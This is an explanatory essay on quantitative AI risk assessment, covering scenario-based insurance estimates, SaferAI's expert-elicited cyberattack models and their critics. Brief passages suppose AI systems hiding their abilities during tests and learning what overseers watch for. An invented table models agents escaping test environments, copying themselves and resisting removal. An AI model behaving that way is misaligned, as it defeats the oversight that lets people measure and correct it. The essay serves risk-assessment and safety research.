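The most serious loss is probably accountability, because AI companies mostly judge their own safety, and critics can check very little when a company says only that a risk is "low". The history of the colliders suggests that companies will not volunteer probabilities. Brookhaven's physicists published an upper bound, Kent used it against them, and CERN's physicists then kept the word "probability" out of their talks. AI executives have a similar reason to be careful, since the nonprofits suing Anthropic quoted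 Dario Amodei's 25% estimate in their complaint. A lawyer would now advise any chief executive to say only that the risk is "foreseeable". If regulators want numbers, they will probably have to require them from every company at once, so that no company is punished for being the only one to give them.

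## Can scenarios and numbers be used together?

A regulator that wants a probability from every AI company also has to say how to calculate it. Nuclear regulators once had a similar problem. They used to argue that even the worst reactor accident would harm nobody outside the plant, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966 experts realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that such an accident was possible but improbable enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of that probability, WASH-1400, in 1975. When work on it began, one adviser questioned whether they should attempt the study before they really knew how to do it.

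Critics attacked the study, and the commission rejected part of it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from faults of that kind. The research group SaferAI tells this history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* because it wants AI risk assessment to make the same change.

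### Filling in the list of catastrophes

Nuclear engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that people who study AI have no such list, and that this is a bigger obstacle than the lack of probabilities. Doctors testing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. But nobody has yet thought of some of the harms AI could cause. Knight's uncertainty is milder, because people can name the events even though they can't assign them probabilities.

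Carpenter and colleagues base their solution on an exercise that American insurers already do. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, insurers receive a description of an invented attack and estimate what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, but the detail lets an insurer work out which of its customers would be in the contaminated area.

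For AI, the procedure would go like this:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, whose normal job is to price insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for kinds of disaster that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
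6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

Government officials or company executives would then use the combined estimate to inform their judgement. The stories can also help them prevent a disaster if each contains a point where somebody could stop it. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride in. The request to the AI system is such a point, because a developer that monitored requests could warn the security services.

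### What the model calculates

The mathematics comes from insurance. Disasters of each kind occur at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes an average loss of ξ. The expected loss per year from each kind is λ × ξ, and these losses can be added together across different kinds of disaster.

Suppose that over ten years AI systems have caused two infrastructure failures, costing $3 billion and $5 billion. That is 0.2 failures a year with an average loss of $4 billion, so the expected loss is $0.8 billion a year. The agency then writes a story about an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, which has never happened. The underwriters decide that such an attack would happen about once in 50 years and cost $100 billion. That adds 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion a year, for a total expected loss of $2.8 billion a year.

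An analyst who looked only at past events would have reported $0.8 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance, π, that this analyst would have thought of the grid attack anyway. The analyst then misses (1 − π)λξ on average, which is $1.5 billion a year if π is one in four. The imagined attack also raises the standard deviation of the yearly loss, a measure of how widely it varies, from just under $2 billion to about $14 billion. There would be no grid attack in about 98 years out of 100, so an insurer that ignored the possibility could look prudent for decades before an attack bankrupted it.

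The formula for what the analyst misses is a little unfair, because it uses the underwriters' estimate as the standard. If the grid attack would really happen only once in 5,000 years, the true expected loss is $0.82 billion, so the analyst who never thought of it is almost exactly right and the underwriters' total is more than three times too high. Carpenter and colleagues include errors in the estimated losses, but assume that the errors average out to zero. They acknowledge that there is "no reality check" for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

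Their main protection against inflated scenarios is to keep the writers and the underwriters apart. A writer may get carried away, but an underwriter who had no part in the story can give it a rate close to zero. This should help with stories that experts would find implausible, but it helps less with Pascal's mugger. If a writer multiplies the deaths in a story by 1,000, the underwriters must divide the rate by at least 1,000 to stop the expected loss from rising, and their experience with fires and hurricanes won't help them decide whether to do so. In their analysis of frightening stories, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows, but they give no evidence that real underwriters' errors do.

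Publishing the stories could also help terrorists, and it could let a misaligned AI system find out what its overseers were watching for and do something else. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the stories secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### From a scenario to a distribution of harm

The underwriters in this scheme may reach their estimates however they like. SaferAI's method makes the reasoning explicit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain it mainly for cyberattacks, where the expected yearly damage is a product of four quantities:

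number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The analysts first describe possible scenarios by attacker, target and method. Standard cybersecurity lists give 560 combinations, so they use past cases and expert advice to pick a few important ones. They divide each attack into steps that must all succeed, then use historical data to estimate every quantity as it would be without AI.

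Next, the analysts ask experts how much AI would change each quantity. "Better AI" is too vague to estimate from, so the analysts tie the question to a test. They ask how likely a criminal gang is to get through this step with full access to an AI system that can reliably solve a certain task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

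To combine the answers, a computer program picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. The analysts can then say, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage, which a regulator could compare with a limit.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice false probabilities. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test was small, with one reviewer and three false figures, but few risk assessors try anything like it.

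### Nine experts on ransomware

A companion report applied the method to nine kinds of AI-aided cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. A full set of answers required 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, all with a range and reasons. According to SaferAI, one scenario takes eight weeks and costs $10,000.

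The experts differed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For these quantities, their disagreement also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

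An expert who knows that most colleagues disagree should usually give a wide range. To check whether experts did this, the report measured the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and how far their best guesses were from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were much surer of themselves than they should have been. The final distribution was also very lopsided, with the average yearly damage higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results.

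For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five invented experts. When they tested this approach on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human answers on average, but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the extra risk from AI could be more than ten times the model's. Using AI-generated answers is therefore an easy way to try out the method, but they are a poor substitute for the experts' answers.

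In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but some of its comparisons may still be useful. Without AI, the ransomware criminals were more likely to fail at gaining administrator rights than at spreading from one computer to the rest of the network. With the AI of late 2025, spreading became the harder step. A business can use this to decide which defence to improve, even if the estimate of total damage is badly wrong.

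### What still stands in the way

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues set out the obstacles that 22 experts had discussed at a workshop. One is that risk modellers haven't agreed on how to represent a scenario. SaferAI follows particular attacks step by step. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) instead maps the factors, including defences, that determine whether a threat crosses a limit. This method shows more of the surrounding system, but its standard form cannot represent feedback, such as victims improving their defences after an attack. It also needs far more estimates as factors are added, since an outcome that depends on ten yes-or-no factors has 1,024 combinations to consider. If two groups model the same danger in these two ways, their answers are hard to compare.

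Another obstacle is that quantities in a model tend to rise and fall together. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be connected, and ten form 45. Most modellers assume that none are, which can change the result a lot. Suppose there will be either 10 or 100 attacks next year, each costing either $1 million or $10 million, with each value equally likely. If the number of attacks and the cost per attack are independent, the expected damage is 55 × $5.5 million, or about $300 million. If AI that makes attacks common also makes them costly, so that the high values always occur together, the expected damage is $505 million.

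Murray and colleagues point out that if a model hides its abilities during tests, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation. They also say that their method probably underestimates tail risks, and that analysts should model these separately.

The data are also poor, because records of cyberattacks seldom show whether AI played a part. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to find out how much damage they would have done without it. Experts can fill some of these gaps, but the workshop paper notes that they struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to start from.

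### One scenario, partly in numbers

A government can put numbers on those steps of a scenario that people understand and judge the rest in words. The table does this for a version of the loss-of-control scenario in which an AI agent escapes while its developer is testing it. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Source of evidence | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from test environments | Company logs | 2 a year | 6 a year | 20 a year |
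| Nobody notices an escape within a day | Staged escapes | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The agent copies itself beyond its developer's reach | Tests on sealed networks | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| It survives every attempt to remove it | No precedent | – | – | – |
| People never regain control | No precedent | – | – | – |

Multiplying the best guesses for the first three steps gives 6 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 a year, or one agent beyond its developer's reach about every 17 years. The lowest values give one in 500 years, and the highest give more than one a year. A simulation would usually give a narrower range, because the values for the three steps are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest unless the steps share a cause.

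The government can use the numbers to choose precautions even with so much uncertainty. If better alarms halved the chance that an escape goes unnoticed, they would also halve the final rate, whatever the other two figures were. An underwriter could also price the damage. If a typical escaped copy did $50 million of damage before somebody removed it, the expected cost would be $3 million a year.

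That figure could mislead people badly, because it covers only the escapes that people contain. Almost all the possible harm is in the last two rows, so the assessors should print their verdict on those rows next to the number. They might write that no AI system has ever held out against a determined effort to remove it, that the most capable systems need specialised hardware, and that nothing known rules out a system holding out in this way. Officials could then ask how likely the last two steps would have to be to justify a precaution, as in a break-even calculation. The assessors would also use words rather than numbers to explain why they chose this scenario over others, and to make any comparison between deaths and the permanent loss of human control.

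Forecasting early signs is an easier way to use numbers. Suppose forecasters think there is a 60% chance that an escaped copy will survive for a month at some point next year if AI systems are becoming able to resist removal, and a 10% chance if they are not. If a copy survives that long, the odds that AI systems are becoming able to resist removal should rise sixfold. Someone who started at 1% would move to about 6%, and someone who started at 50% to about 86%. If no copy survives that long, the odds should fall by a little more than half. The two people can agree on how much the evidence should change the odds without agreeing on a starting probability.

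Assessors who want to cover every step can use rough bands. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, places dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. A proposal for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues covers harm from marginal to globally catastrophic. It uses ten levels and bands that span orders of magnitude, which are wide enough for crude estimates.

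### Do the numbers bring back false precision?

People turned to judging scenarios because they had no reliable probabilities, so it may seem odd to break a scenario into parts and guess a probability for each. When a computer runs thousands of simulations using those guesses, readers may forget that all the inputs were opinions.

In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader named Fabien made a sharper version of this objection. SaferAI had said that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. Fabien replied that if experts agree on those but still disagree about the total risk, they must disagree with how the analysts combine the answers. Multiplying the agreed figures then "just hides the massive uncertainty in an organizer-chosen model". He also said the ransomware model doesn't account for profitable attacks attracting more attackers, victims improving their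 defences after losing money, or the chance that a government would step in if the damage became very large. An expert asked directly to estimate next year's damage would probably take these into account.

SaferAI accepts part of this criticism. Its models do hold defences constant and treat the quantities as independent. But it says that experts who answer one broad question often have different scenarios in mind, so their agreement or disagreement means little. It cites older studies in which people gave better estimates after breaking a question down, but admits that these may not apply to AI. It also wants to know which steps the risk comes from, which a single total would not show. For loss of control, it is using a very different, more qualitative approach.

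In the nuclear case, the detailed breakdown was useful even though critics rejected many of the probabilities, and the finding about ransomware criminals may be useful in the same way. This is a good reason to publish the steps but a weaker reason to publish the total, because engineers could observe many pumps and valves failing, whereas nobody has watched an AI system try to resist removal. Fabien's objection is strongest when a regulator compares the total with a legal limit, since a company could then pass or fail because of an assumption that most experts reject.

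Some of the dispute can be tested. Researchers could randomly assign cybersecurity experts either to forecast next year's ransomware damage directly or to estimate it step by step, then see which group was more accurate over several years. SaferAI hopes to use both approaches but hasn't had the time or money. It also plans to publish predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. It has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

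Murray and colleagues describe one prediction that outsiders could check. One of their models implies that once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws, criminal groups will on average carry out substantially more attacks in which they both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would be strong evidence against the model. An increase could still have other explanations, because AI and criminals' methods are both changing quickly.

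The underwriters in *Dark Speculation* are harder to test, though Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it. An agency could give the same story to two panels that work separately. If their estimates of the rate differed a hundredfold, there would be little point in publishing an average. The agency could also include disguised versions of obscure real disasters and compare the estimated losses with the actual ones. Accurate loss estimates would show that underwriters can judge the damage from an event described to them, but not that they know how often an unprecedented event will happen.
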